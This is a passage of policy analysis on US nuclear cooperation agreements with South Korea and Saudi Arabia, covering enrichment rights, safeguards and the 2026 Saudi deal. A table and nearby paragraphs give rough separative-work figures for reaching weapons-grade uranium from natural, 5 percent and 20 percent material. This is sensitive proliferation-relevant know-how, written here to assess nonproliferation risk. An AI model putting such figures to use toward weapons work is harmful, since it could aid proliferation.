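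Nuclear disputes have in turn delayed the investment talks. In September the two governments postponed an investment memorandum because they disagreed over whether to build American or Korean reactors and over South Korean participation in a pyroprocessing project, according to 김 (2026), in *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'...한미 협상 왜 늦어지나*. The American side wanted to tie this reprocessing project to the investment. A dispute over Coupang, an American-based online retailer, has also slowed the talks, according to Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*.

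Congress created consent rights to prevent proliferation, but the wider talks with South Korea over enrichment and reprocessing have become tied to trade. That may help Washington in the short run. It also weakens the American claim to judge only the risk of proliferation, because more South Korean investment in the United States would not reduce the risk posed by a plant.

An American official said in Seoul on 29 October that there were opportunities to work together on enrichment and reprocessing, but that "there are a lot of issues" to settle under the 123 agreement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. The official also called South Korean companies almost indispensable to the American plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. Doosan, a South Korean manufacturer, made major parts for the newest large American reactors,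 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In the 1970s South Korea needed American reactors far more than the United States needed South Korean industry, but now each needs the other's industry, so Seoul can ask for more.

The next day a senior South Korean presidential official said the security talks remained on hold, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. The revised 123 agreement that Seoul wants would have to go back to Congress, where Democratic committee chairs could hold critical hearings and press for conditions even without the votes to block it. Seoul may find it quicker to seek consent under the existing agreement, which would avoid a review of the whole text.

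Saudi Arabia's agreement with the United States has also given South Korea a new argument. Four days after Washington signed the agreement, which leaves the kingdom a path to enrichment, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) called for similar flexibility for South Korea. An ally with half a century of experience in nuclear power can reasonably ask why a country with no power reactors should get better terms. However, South Korea already has a legal path to enrichment, and its difficulty has been getting Washington to act on it.

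### Why submarine fuel is a separate question

In the same fact sheet, the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, which people often confuse with civil enrichment. 123 agreements exclude military use, so the submarines need a separate legal basis. Seoul is seeking an arrangement under Section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act, which deals with military cooperation, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said before the June talks that the request on enrichment and reprocessing was "purely for civilian and commercial purposes".

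The submarine plan does not require South Korea to enrich uranium. Cho reports in *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards* that South Korea told the IAEA it would import uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent and make the fuel at home. By mid-November it had not named a supplier. On 8 October it held its first technical talks with the agency about Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which allows normal inspections to be suspended temporarily for material in a permitted military use. China argued at the IAEA's board that all member states should first agree on how to monitor the fuel. The United States answered that the agency already had the authority to negotiate.

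The two programmes could still affect each other. A government with nuclear submarines would have another reason to want its own enrichment plant, especially if a foreign supplier hesitated. Some of its uranium would also be on board the submarines, outside normal inspections. A written agreement on civil enrichment could reduce this risk by barring the plant from supplying the navy, even with uranium from outside the United States.

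### How strong South Korea's reasons are

Fuel security is Seoul's best civil reason for wanting to enrich uranium. South Korea imports all its enriched uranium. According to Orta, 45 percent of the 2024 imports came from Russia. The figures probably include some unenriched uranium, since they also list Canada and Australia, which do not enrich commercially. South Korea does, however, depend on Russia.

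South Korea could also use a commercial-size enrichment plant. By the same arithmetic as for Barakah, its light-water reactors need roughly 3 million SWU a year, more than four times as much as Barakah does. At $200 per SWU, that would cost about $600 million a year. A plant that met all of this demand would cost about €1.2 billion to €2 billion to build, based on the construction costs of the French projects. The investment is not absurd, but South Korea would face the same technical and price risks as the Emirates.

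South Korea could also secure its fuel abroad. In February 2025 KHNP signed a ten-year contract with Centrus, an American enrichment company, and has since discussed investing in expanding enrichment in the United States. This would replace Russian supply without putting centrifuges in South Korea, but it would also make the country more dependent on the United States, whose consent it already needs for enrichment.

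Pyroprocessing would do little to solve the storage problem soon. South Korea held about 19,110 tonnes of spent fuel in 2024, and two of its oldest plants, Kori and Hanbit, will run out of space by the early 2030s. A plant that treated 100 tonnes a year would need about 190 years to process the existing stock. It would also produce waste that needed permanent disposal. Steel and concrete casks can hold the fuel safely for decades, and KHNP wants regulatory approval for a domestic design by 2027. South Korean law provides for an interim storage site by 2050 and a permanent disposal site by 2060. Local opposition could delay both, but residents may object to a reprocessing plant too.

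The export argument for enrichment is weaker than the fuel security argument. Rosatom can offer customers reactors and fuel together, and a South Korean company with its own enrichment could make a similar offer. But South Korea won reactor contracts in the Emirates and, more recently, the Czech Republic without enriching uranium, and it already supplies Barakah's fuel assemblies.

The concern about latent capability is harder to dismiss in South Korea than in most countries. Recent polls have regularly found that around 70 percent of South Koreans favour having their own nuclear weapons, and a survey the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published in 2022 put the figure at 71 percent. Support tends to fall when pollsters mention sanctions or the loss of American troops. President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that his country might build nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew.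 His government soon returned to its usual policy of not seeking them, and Lee's government asks only for civil nuclear rights, but a 20-year agreement will outlast several presidents.

An enrichment plant large enough to meet South Korea's civil demand could produce enough highly enriched uranium for more than 500 bombs a year if its centrifuges were rearranged. IAEA inspectors would probably notice such a change quickly. But the plant would still shorten the time Washington had to respond, and South Korea already has capable engineers and missiles.

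South Korea's need for foreign nuclear fuel is now one of the strongest restraints on a weapons programme. If it left the NPT, suppliers could cut off the enriched uranium that produces nearly 30 percent of its electricity. A domestic enrichment plant and a large stock of natural uranium would together protect the country from an unjust embargo, but also from one meant to stop it from building a bomb. American negotiators could limit this protection by consenting only to a small plant under joint management, with its output tied to the needs of particular reactors. Such a plant would give South Korea experience with enrichment and some insurance against a short interruption in supply, but much less independence than Seoul wants.

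## Why Saudi Arabia refused the pledge

Saudi Arabia started from the same position as the Emirates. On 16 May 2008, less than four weeks after the Emirates signed their memorandum of understanding with the United States, the Saudi foreign minister signed a similar one in Riyadh. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Cooperation in Nuclear Energy and Other Energy Fields*, Saudi Arabia affirmed its intent to rely on the world fuel market "as an alternative to the pursuit of enrichment and reprocessing", and the United States affirmed its intent to support that market so that Saudi Arabia would have a reliable supply. The White House (2008) expected the arrangement to show Saudi leadership as "a positive non-proliferation model for the region". The memorandum did not bind either government. The Emirates turned their own statement into a binding article within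 13 months, but Saudi Arabia never did.

### Where the talks stopped

Most public knowledge of the negotiations comes from *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The State and Energy departments gave GAO little information, and it could not interview Saudi officials, so it relied heavily on more than 30 other people, including former officials, congressional staff and industry representatives. Its account is therefore more reliable about what the United States asked for than about why Saudi Arabia refused.

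Formal talks began in 2012, when the Obama administration gave Saudi officials a draft agreement with the nine conditions that American law requires. The Saudis accepted "the vast majority" of the conditions, and the roughly three pages of text that remained open covered the hardest questions. The two sides disagreed about an Additional Protocol and restrictions on enrichment and reprocessing, which the Atomic Energy Act does not require, and about some provisions that it does require. GAO does not name those provisions, but American consent rights over enrichment and reprocessing are a likely candidate. If so, Saudi Arabia was resisting even the ordinary terms that South Korea and Vietnam accepted.

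Little happened for the next five years. In December 2013 a company applied for permission to share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia. The application was returned without approval in July 2016 because the Saudi government had not responded to a State Department request for nonproliferation assurances.

Interest revived in 2017, when Saudi Arabia approved a national nuclear plan in July and in October invited the United States, South Korea, China, Russia and France to compete for its first power reactors. Between March 2017 and January 2018, the National Security Council, which coordinates American foreign policy in the White House, held at least seven meetings on nuclear cooperation with the kingdom. American and Saudi negotiators met in London in March 2018 but left the 2012 text unchanged.

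The first Trump administration was inconsistent in how firmly it sought the ban. In November 2017 its nominee to run nonproliferation policy at the State Department called the gold standard a "desired outcome". Six months later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo testified that Washington had asked the Saudis for a gold standard agreement, and that he had asked the same of Iran. In September 2019 Energy Secretary Rick Perry wrote to his Saudi counterpart that the kingdom had to sign an Additional Protocol and forgo enrichment and reprocessing for the term of the agreement. These terms were weaker than those of the Emirati ban, which can outlast the Emirati agreement.

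Former officials told GAO that a temporary ban on enrichment would give the two countries more time to find terms they could both accept. Another person GAO interviewed thought the ban would please nobody. In this person's view, the Saudis would dislike it, and the United States would have less influence over their decision on enrichment once it expired, because they would already have an agreement and some nuclear infrastructure.

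Five days after Perry's letter, the new Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that the kingdom still intended to explore enrichment. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying that year, "We want to go for the full cycle."

The disagreement continued under President Biden, but his administration made nuclear cooperation part of larger negotiations for Saudi Arabia to establish diplomatic relations with Israel. In September 2023 unnamed American and Israeli officials told the press that Washington was considering an American-run enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia. This would have allowed centrifuges on Saudi soil, so the dispute shifted to who would control them. The war that began in Israel and Gaza the next month interrupted the negotiations, and Biden left office without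 an agreement.

### Whether Saudi uranium is a reason to enrich

Saudi officials usually justify enrichment by pointing to the kingdom's own uranium. In January 2023 Prince Abdulaziz said Saudi Arabia would use its national resources, "including in joint ventures with willing partners", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Energy Minister*. He wanted to produce yellowcake (the concentrate that uranium mills make from ore), enrich uranium and manufacture fuel for Saudi reactors and for export.

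Saudi Arabia's uranium deposits are poorly suited to this plan. The Arms Control Association reports that *Uranium 2022*, a survey by the IAEA and the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, judged them "severely uneconomic" to mine. The kingdom had spent more than $37 million on exploration since 2017. Its best-known deposit contains low concentrations of uranium in hard granite.

Even high-grade uranium ore would be a poor reason to enrich, because a mining country can sell its uranium or have it enriched abroad. Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country but has no enrichment plant.

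Saudi Arabia's own demand would also be small. It plans two 1.4-gigawatt reactors, which together would have half the capacity of Barakah. By the same arithmetic, they would need about 345,000 SWU a year, costing about $70 million at $200 per SWU. An enrichment plant of that size would cost €140 million to €235 million at the French projects' rates, and probably more in a country that has never built one. The kingdom could easily afford the plant but would save little by building it. The best commercial argument for enrichment is exports, because American utilities will have to replace Russian fuel after 2028 and enrichment prices have risen steeply. But Saudi Arabia could profit from the same shortage by buying into a plant in Europe or the United States, which even the Emirati pledge would allow.

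Expensive ore is more useful to a government that worries about losing its supply, or that wants uranium no supplier can control. Two Saudi reactors would need roughly 460 tonnes of natural uranium a year, while enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb can be made from about 5.5 tonnes. A deposit far too poor for a fuel industry could therefore still supply a weapons programme.

Saudi Arabia has a much stronger economic case for reactors than for enrichment. Oil and gas generated 99 percent of its electricity in 2023, with oil alone at about 41 percent, and reactors would free some of that fuel for the kingdom to sell. The Emirates had the same motive and concluded that they could have reactors without enriching uranium.

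### Equality with Iran, and independence from Washington

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave Saudi Arabia a stronger argument against the pledge. Iran agreed to temporary limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States had thus accepted enrichment by an adversary that had broken its safeguards obligations, while asking Saudi Arabia, a partner, to give it up permanently. One person told GAO that American officials may have raised the idea of a temporary ban on Saudi enrichment in response to Saudi complaints about the deal.

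The comparison with Iran has limits. The 2015 deal restricted thousands of centrifuges that Iran already had, whereas Saudi Arabia had none. After President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, Pompeo could truthfully say that he was asking both countries to forgo enrichment, although Iran kept enriching. Saudi Arabia had already refused the pledge in 2012, before the deal. Iran's programme probably influenced that refusal, but the American concession to Iran came too late to have caused it.

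Saudi Arabia may also have objected to giving one foreign government a veto over its nuclear industry. The NPT allows it to enrich uranium under safeguards, and the pledge would have taken that freedom away for the benefit of a supplier it might not use. The kingdom's public account contains little about this. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi-US Nuclear Cooperation Anchors Kingdom’s Economic, Industrial Transformation*, a sympathetic history of the talks in a Saudi-owned newspaper, mentions the 2008 memorandum but omits both the kingdom's stated intent to buy its fuel abroad and the long dispute about enrichment. It presents the fuel cycle as part of an industrial policy to train Saudi specialists and acquire advanced technology.

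Saudi Arabia's refusal of the Additional Protocol is better evidence, because commercial reasons cannot explain it. The protocol would let inspectors see more of the kingdom's nuclear programme but leave it free to mine, enrich and export uranium. In March 2019, Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, publicly encouraged Saudi Arabia to conclude an Additional Protocol (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The kingdom has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, but a Small Quantities Protocol suspended most of the agreement's rules until the end of 2024.

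In 2020, press reports claimed that China had helped Saudi Arabia build a yellowcake mill, which the kingdom denied. It declined to comment on reports of another undeclared site. The Arms Control Association finds no evidence that Saudi Arabia has violated the NPT. Argentina and Brazil also reject the Additional Protocol, and no one now accuses them of seeking a bomb. The Saudi position could reflect a wish for autonomy or a wish to hide a weapons option, and an Additional Protocol would have helped outsiders tell which.

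### The promise to match an Iranian bomb

In March 2018, the month of the London talks, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that Saudi Arabia did not want a nuclear bomb, but that "if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, we will follow suit as soon as possible". He was repeating an established position. King Abdullah had reportedly said something similar in 2009, as had Prince Turki al-Faisal, a former intelligence chief, in 2012. Two foreign ministers made comparable statements in 2018 and 2022. In September 2023 the crown prince said that if Iran acquired a weapon, "we have to get one" (Davenport, 2025, *U.S., Saudi Arabia Announce Nuclear Cooperation*).

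Some of the people GAO interviewed took these statements as a message to Iran. Others said that lower-ranking Saudi officials had also been open to nuclear weapons, and that Washington should take the intention seriously. The statements can be both a message to Iran and a serious intention. A threat to match an Iranian bomb may discourage Iran from building one, and it may also persuade the United States to offer Saudi Arabia more protection so that the kingdom never has to carry out the threat.

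The pledge would have made Saudi Arabia's threat to match an Iranian bomb "as soon as possible" much less believable. A country that has no way to make weapons material, and has promised never to acquire one, cannot act that quickly unless another state gives it a weapon. A civilian enrichment plant would make the threat more believable even if the kingdom never misused the plant. This explains the refusal better than the price of nuclear fuel does, though Saudi officials say that their programme is entirely peaceful.

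The statements also made an agreement harder to get, so they were unwise if the kingdom wanted only American reactors. They gave members of Congress a simple reason to insist on both the ban and the Additional Protocol. From fiscal year 2020 to 2025, Congress restricted the use of Export-Import Bank funds for nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia until the kingdom met similar conditions.

### What other suppliers could offer

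In January 2019 Saudi Arabia announced that it had received proposals from all five countries it had approached. By July 2024 the approved bidders for the two reactors it wants to build were reportedly China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF, KEPCO and Rosatom. No American company could deliver a reactor without a 123 agreement, so each year without one seemed to make the United States more likely to lose the contract.

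Having other potential suppliers gave Riyadh bargaining power, but less than their number suggests. South Korea's KEPCO might need American permission, as it did at Barakah. Saudi Arabia also extended the bidding several times and had not chosen a builder by November 2025, eight years after it first approached suppliers. It could have signed with a Russian, Chinese or French supplier if any had offered everything it wanted. The delay suggests the kingdom wanted something only Washington could provide, whether technology, protection or a closer alliance.

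Several people told GAO that an ordinary 123 agreement would at least bar Saudi Arabia from separating plutonium from an American reactor's fuel without U.S. consent. Some added that other suppliers probably would not require such consent. This is a sound argument for signing without the gold standard if Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy a Russian reactor with no such condition. As with Vietnam, though, the argument holds only if American companies actually make sales.

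The evidence is weak that Russia or China would supply Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology if the United States refused, as supporters of a Saudi agreement often claim. Both countries already have nuclear cooperation arrangements with the kingdom, and Chinese geologists have helped it look for uranium, but neither has provided enrichment technology. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines call for an Additional Protocol or other suitable safeguards before such a sale. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, also has a commercial reason to refuse, because it likes to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life and a customer with enrichment technology could stop buying it.

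Saudi Arabia had been openly interested in enrichment for years, and nobody had sold it a plant. A sale was still possible. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are voluntary, and a government might break them to win a large reactor order or a political ally. Pakistan has centrifuges and does not belong to the group. But while Saudi Arabia could credibly threaten to buy reactors elsewhere, the threat that it would buy enrichment elsewhere was mostly speculation by Americans. Washington could have offered ordinary consent rights to compete for the reactors without offering to help with enrichment.

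### When Washington stopped insisting

On 18 November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Prince Abdulaziz signed a joint declaration that negotiations were complete. The White House announced that American companies would be the kingdom's "civil nuclear cooperation partners of choice". In the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary and Saudi Arabia's Energy Minister Announce Deal* (2025), Wright promised a "firm commitment to nonproliferation" and mentioned bilateral safeguards, but not the Additional Protocol. The next day he told Fox News that the deal included "no enrichment". He may have meant only the declaration, since the text of the 123 agreement was still secret.

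About six days after the declaration, the administration sent Congress the report that the 2019 law requires when a partner has no Additional Protocol. *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* (Davenport 2026) describes a copy. According to the report, the two countries would conclude a bilateral safeguards agreement, with IAEA involvement, for the most sensitive areas of "potential nuclear cooperation": enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication and reprocessing. The report does not say that Saudi Arabia will enrich uranium, but the two governments would hardly need safeguards for enrichment if they had agreed to ban it. The administration had therefore evidently dropped the gold standard as well as the Additional Protocol.

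The United States had begun retreating from the gold standard years earlier. In his 2019 letter, Perry gave up the demand that the pledge be permanent, and the 2023 plan for an American-run plant accepted enrichment on Saudi territory in principle. Dropping the requirement for an Additional Protocol was still a large further concession. The first Trump administration had said in June 2019 that it would not sign an agreement without one, and the second dropped that condition five months after American forces bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

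The administration argued in its report that taking part in the Saudi programme would keep strategic competitors out and help the United States regain its leadership of the world nuclear market. The people GAO had interviewed five years earlier disagreed about similar claims. One said that American influence over nonproliferation rules depended on leadership in nuclear energy. Another pointed out that the United States had kept its influence even though it had not been a major exporter for decades.

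Squassoni concludes in Arms Control Today that Washington "purchased exclusivity with sensitive nuclear technology", and that the Saudi promise to prefer American companies is unenforceable. She also thinks the administration had an unspoken aim of remaking the Middle East. Her explanation fits the events, since Riyadh had made no comparable concession on enrichment or inspections in the 13 years since the first formal talks. It mainly offered business and a closer partnership, and had not established relations with Israel, which Biden had wanted in return.

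Congress had little chance to influence the agreement during the talks. A former committee staff member told GAO about learning of the 2018 London meeting from a press article a few days beforehand, and others said the executive branch shared information only after senators held up nominations. Risch and Shaheen repeated in November 2025 that a Saudi agreement had to meet the gold standard, but their statements did not oblige the President to reopen the text. Once the 90-day wait under the 2019 law ended in late February 2026, he could send Congress the agreement's proliferation assessment.

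## The 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia

On 16 July 2026 President Trump signed the determination that the Atomic Energy Act requires before a 123 agreement can go ahead, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on 20 July and Prince Abdulaziz on 22 July. They also signed an agreement on inspections. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) calls the two agreements the legal foundation for a decades-long partnership worth billions of dollars.

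The 123 agreement would run for 30 years. It calls for building Westinghouse AP1000 reactors at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*. Westinghouse is not guaranteed the work, however. Saudi Arabia agrees to use "Qualified Suppliers" for reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle, but the Arms Control Association, which reviewed the documents sent to Congress, notes that the definition is loose. A company qualifies if it holds or has applied for a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence, or if the Department of Energy funds it or authorises its operations. The two governments can also accept any other company in writing, so KEPCO or EDF might still build the reactors if Washington agreed.

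Saudi Arabia does not renounce enrichment or reprocessing in the agreement and does not have to adopt an Additional Protocol. Two side letters on how to carry out the agreement remain classified. Some of the deal's best-known terms, including an American-run enrichment plant and a ten-year wait before Saudi Arabia may turn elsewhere, come from press reports and may be in those letters.

### The steps from a joint study to an enrichment plant

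The House printed the agreement as House Document 119-191. In the passages that the Arms Control Association quotes from it, Saudi Arabia has to go through several steps before it can enrich uranium covered by the agreement:

1. When the agreement takes effect, the two countries begin a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study. They look at whether enrichment could be commercially feasible in both countries, which technologies might suit Saudi Arabia, whether the IAEA could safeguard them, and how they would affect the risk of proliferation.
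2. After the study, the two governments may agree in writing that the uranium can be enriched. Either may refuse.
3. If they agree, enrichment may go up to 5 percent uranium-235.
4. Going above 5 percent, to a maximum of 20, requires a second joint study of high-assay low-enriched uranium, the industry's name for material in that range.
5. The transfer of American enrichment technology needs its own authorisation. The governments will consult about it after the first study, including about the approvals that each country's own law requires.

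South Korea's 2015 agreement has a similar procedure, with a study, a written agreement and a 20 percent ceiling. The Saudi version is more favourable in two ways. It has a timetable, whereas the commission that was supposed to examine South Korea's options stopped meeting after 2018, leaving South Korea waiting. The United States can still refuse Saudi Arabia after two years, but will find it harder to postpone a decision indefinitely. The Saudi text also raises the possibility of using American technology, while the talks with South Korea do not cover transferring it. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

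The study covers conversion as well as enrichment. Conversion turns yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, the compound that goes into centrifuges. In *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026), Richard Nephew, a former American official who worked on the Iran negotiations, counts the inclusion of conversion as one of the text's strengths, because a country that converts large amounts of uranium can divert some of it to a secret enrichment plant. He recalls that conversion work in August 2005 put Iran on the path to the UN Security Council. He concludes that Saudi Arabia will not be able to make large quantities of uranium hexafluoride. That holds if Saudi Arabia does all its conversion within the agreement, which the public passages do not clearly require.

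The same doubt applies to enrichment. The written consent concerns uranium that the United States supplies or that American equipment produces. Like other partners, Saudi Arabia could in principle enrich its own uranium in a plant that uses no American technology. The promise to use qualified suppliers might prevent a Russian or Chinese company from building such a plant, but it would not obviously stop Saudi Arabia from building one alone.

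The reported ten-year wait would partly close this gap. According to the Wall Street Journal, as the Arms Control Association summarises it, Saudi Arabia could develop its own enrichment programme or work with another supplier after ten years if the study does not support an American-built plant. Ordinary consent rights would not stop Saudi Arabia from starting such a programme at once, so a binding promise to wait would be a temporary version of the gold standard, much like the one former officials suggested to GAO. Critics treat the option to enrich after ten years as a concession, and it is one compared with the Emirati ban. The value of the promise depends on whether it exists, whether it is binding, and when the ten years begin.

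### How much protection the 5 percent limit gives

Nephew writes that the 5 percent limit, if inspectors can verify it, will keep Saudi Arabia "a reasonable distance" from being able to produce weapons-usable uranium. The separative work formula used earlier for Barakah gives a rough idea of that distance. Making the 28 kg of 90 percent uranium needed for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,800 SWU. Most of that work goes into the early stages, because the plant must process a lot of material to remove the first large share of uranium-238.

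| Starting material | Amount needed for one bomb | Work already done | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 5.5 tonnes | None | 5,800 SWU |
| Uranium at 5 percent | About 580 kg | About 80 percent | 1,200 SWU |
| Uranium at 20 percent | About 130 kg | More than 90 percent | 440 SWU |

These figures assume that the tails contain 0.25 percent uranium-235 when the plant starts from natural uranium, and the same concentration as natural uranium when it starts from enriched uranium.

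A plant just large enough to fuel the two planned Saudi reactors would have a capacity of about 345,000 SWU a year and could do the last 1,200 SWU in little more than a day. Its operators would first have to rearrange the centrifuges, which would take much longer and which inspectors would probably notice. The limit therefore helps mainly by giving inspectors a clear line to check. If they found uranium at 8 percent, they would know something was wrong while the material was still far below weapons grade.

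The possibility of enriching uranium to 20 percent weakens this protection. Some research reactors and new reactor designs use such fuel, but the two large reactors that Saudi Arabia plans do not need it. In KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*, Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association says that the agreement describes the second study only vaguely, and that Washington rightly objected when Iran enriched to 20 percent. The United States can reject the higher level. A smaller plant would also reduce the danger, but the passages the Arms Control Association quotes set no limit on size.

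### What inspectors may see

The bilateral safeguards agreement is the administration's substitute for an Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors would carry it out, so the agency's board has to approve it. The two countries may not begin any joint nuclear work until the agreement is in place.

It applies to "covered sites", where all conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing under the 123 agreement, and the related research, must take place. Within 180 days, Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of these sites and a description of each building's contents and use. It must also report nuclear imports from the United States, exports of material covered by the agreement and any related manufacturing of nuclear equipment, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle activities. It must update this information every year.

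Inspectors can visit a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice if they are already there. The IAEA decides how often to go, but it must keep visits to the minimum needed for their purpose. Inspectors may also take environmental samples at specific locations. They typically wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, which can find tiny particles of uranium and measure their enrichment. An operator who had briefly exceeded the limit would have difficulty removing every trace.

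These are real additions to Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards agreement. At an American-built enrichment plant, they might give inspectors about as much access as an Additional Protocol would, but an Additional Protocol would give inspectors more access in the rest of the country.

| Subject | Bilateral safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Places open to inspectors | Covered sites | Also workshops, laboratories and other places without nuclear material |
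| Uranium mines and mills that Saudi Arabia runs alone | Apparently excluded | Included |
| Suspicious undeclared places | Consultations if visits to covered sites leave a question open | The IAEA can ask for access |
| Environmental sampling | At specific locations | Also across wide areas |
| Reporting on research and imports | Limited to cooperation with the United States | Covers the national programme |

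Suppose a foreign intelligence service told the IAEA that a workshop outside Riyadh was making centrifuge parts. The workshop would contain no uranium and would not be a covered site. Under an Additional Protocol, inspectors could ask to visit it at short notice. Under the bilateral agreement, Saudi Arabia would apparently not have to open it. The United States and Saudi Arabia would have to consult the IAEA "immediately" if visits to covered sites left a question unanswered. The agency could also request a special inspection under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, but it has very rarely done so, and a government can resist such a request.

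This gap matters because a government that wanted a bomb would have good reason to build a small secret plant instead of misusing an inspected one. The State Department's unclassified proliferation assessment says the bilateral agreement adds confidence against the "possible diversion" of material, which is a different problem from undeclared work. The assessment also mentions the reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah and notes that the kingdom lacks comprehensive export controls. Members of Congress were troubled by the same weakness in the Emirates in 2009.

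Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is less worried than the critics and has said that the inspection provisions are satisfactory even without an Additional Protocol, according to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. His opinion matters because his inspectors would do the work. He also has an interest in getting more access to Saudi Arabia than the agency has now, which the agreement would provide. His view and the critics' are compatible if he is comparing the agreement with current inspections and they are comparing it with the protocol.

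It is unclear whether the arrangement would satisfy the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines on enrichment exports. The administration could argue that the bilateral agreement counts as the "appropriate safeguards" that the guidelines accept until an Additional Protocol is in force. But that exception is meant for countries waiting for a protocol to take effect, and Saudi Arabia has not promised to adopt one. The proliferation assessment does not discuss this problem.

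### How a black-box plant would work

According to press reports, the United States might build and operate an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia without giving Saudis access to the centrifuges. American staff would install, run and repair the machines, which would enrich uranium hexafluoride. Saudi Arabia would provide the land, the power and perhaps much of the money, and would receive reactor fuel or income from selling it.

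The passages that the Arms Control Association quotes from the public text leave it to the two governments to "develop arrangements and procedures" for any enrichment, and do not describe such a plant. But Nephew argues that a ban elsewhere in the agreement makes a black box the only legal option. The United States may not transfer "restricted data", a category in the Atomic Energy Act that includes secret information about producing material for weapons or reactors. Details of how American centrifuges work almost certainly fall into this category, and Nephew thinks Washington is very unlikely to declassify them. If they stay classified, American companies could supply an enrichment plant only by keeping its workings secret.

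A legal ban on transferring information cannot ensure that none leaks. The Arms Control Association expects some risk during the joint study, when experts from both countries compare technologies. The Saudi nuclear regulator may need to know how the plant works to judge whether it is safe, and Saudi Arabia must describe the plant to the IAEA. Even if nobody learns how to make a centrifuge, local staff and contractors could learn to handle uranium hexafluoride, maintain vacuum and power systems, and manage a nuclear site. A secret programme would need all these skills, though the centrifuge would remain the hardest part.

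Seizure is a more serious danger than leakage, because it could happen quickly. The Arms Control Association warns that Saudi Arabia could try to seize or nationalise the plant if relations broke down. Saudi engineers might struggle to run the unfamiliar machines and could wreck some of them. But they would have working centrifuges to study, and probably a stock of enriched uranium. A plant sized for the two reactors would produce about 840 kg of uranium enriched to 5 percent each week, more than enough starting material for one bomb. Washington could reduce this danger by limiting the plant's size and promptly moving the enriched uranium abroad.

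War could damage the plant or force its staff to leave. The United States has been at war with Iran for nine months, and a drone has already hit equipment at Barakah. If Iran or one of its allies attacked an American-run plant in Saudi Arabia, the United States would have to decide whether to defend it, evacuate it or destroy the machines. The Arms Control Association wants Congress to ask how the administration plans to handle these cases. Some Saudi leaders may like the arrangement because an American plant with American staff would give Washington another reason to protect the kingdom.

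It is also unclear who would supply the centrifuges, because the United States itself is short of enrichment capacity. The joint study may consider technologies that American companies have yet to develop or demonstrate in the United States. An industry source quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) cited the study and how slowly companies build reactors and enrichment plants. If the study started this month, it would end in December 2028, and licensing and building a plant would take years more.

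### President Trump's two statements

President Trump has denied that the agreement allows enrichment. He is right that it does not authorise any by itself, because enriching the uranium it covers would require a further written agreement. But the text expressly says that the uranium "may be enriched" if the two governments agree after the study, and it limits the level of enrichment.

The President may have meant that he would never consent, but that promise may not settle the matter. Even if the agreement took effect in mid-December 2026, the two-year study would end only about five weeks before the next president takes office in January 2029. Further delay in starting the study could leave the decision to his successor.

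The President also posted on 23 July, the day after the announcement, that the agreement was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which the Emirates, Bahrain and Morocco established relations with Israel. The text of the agreement does not mention the accords. According to Nephew, the President delayed sending the agreement to Congress over this issue but eventually sent it without the condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, reports that Saudi officials have avoided contradicting him in public.

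He can still enforce the condition because the agreement takes effect only after Congress finishes its review and the two governments exchange diplomatic letters. Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports that he has suggested withholding the American letter until Riyadh normalises relations with Israel. He would lose this leverage once the governments exchanged letters, although Washington would still control individual export licences.

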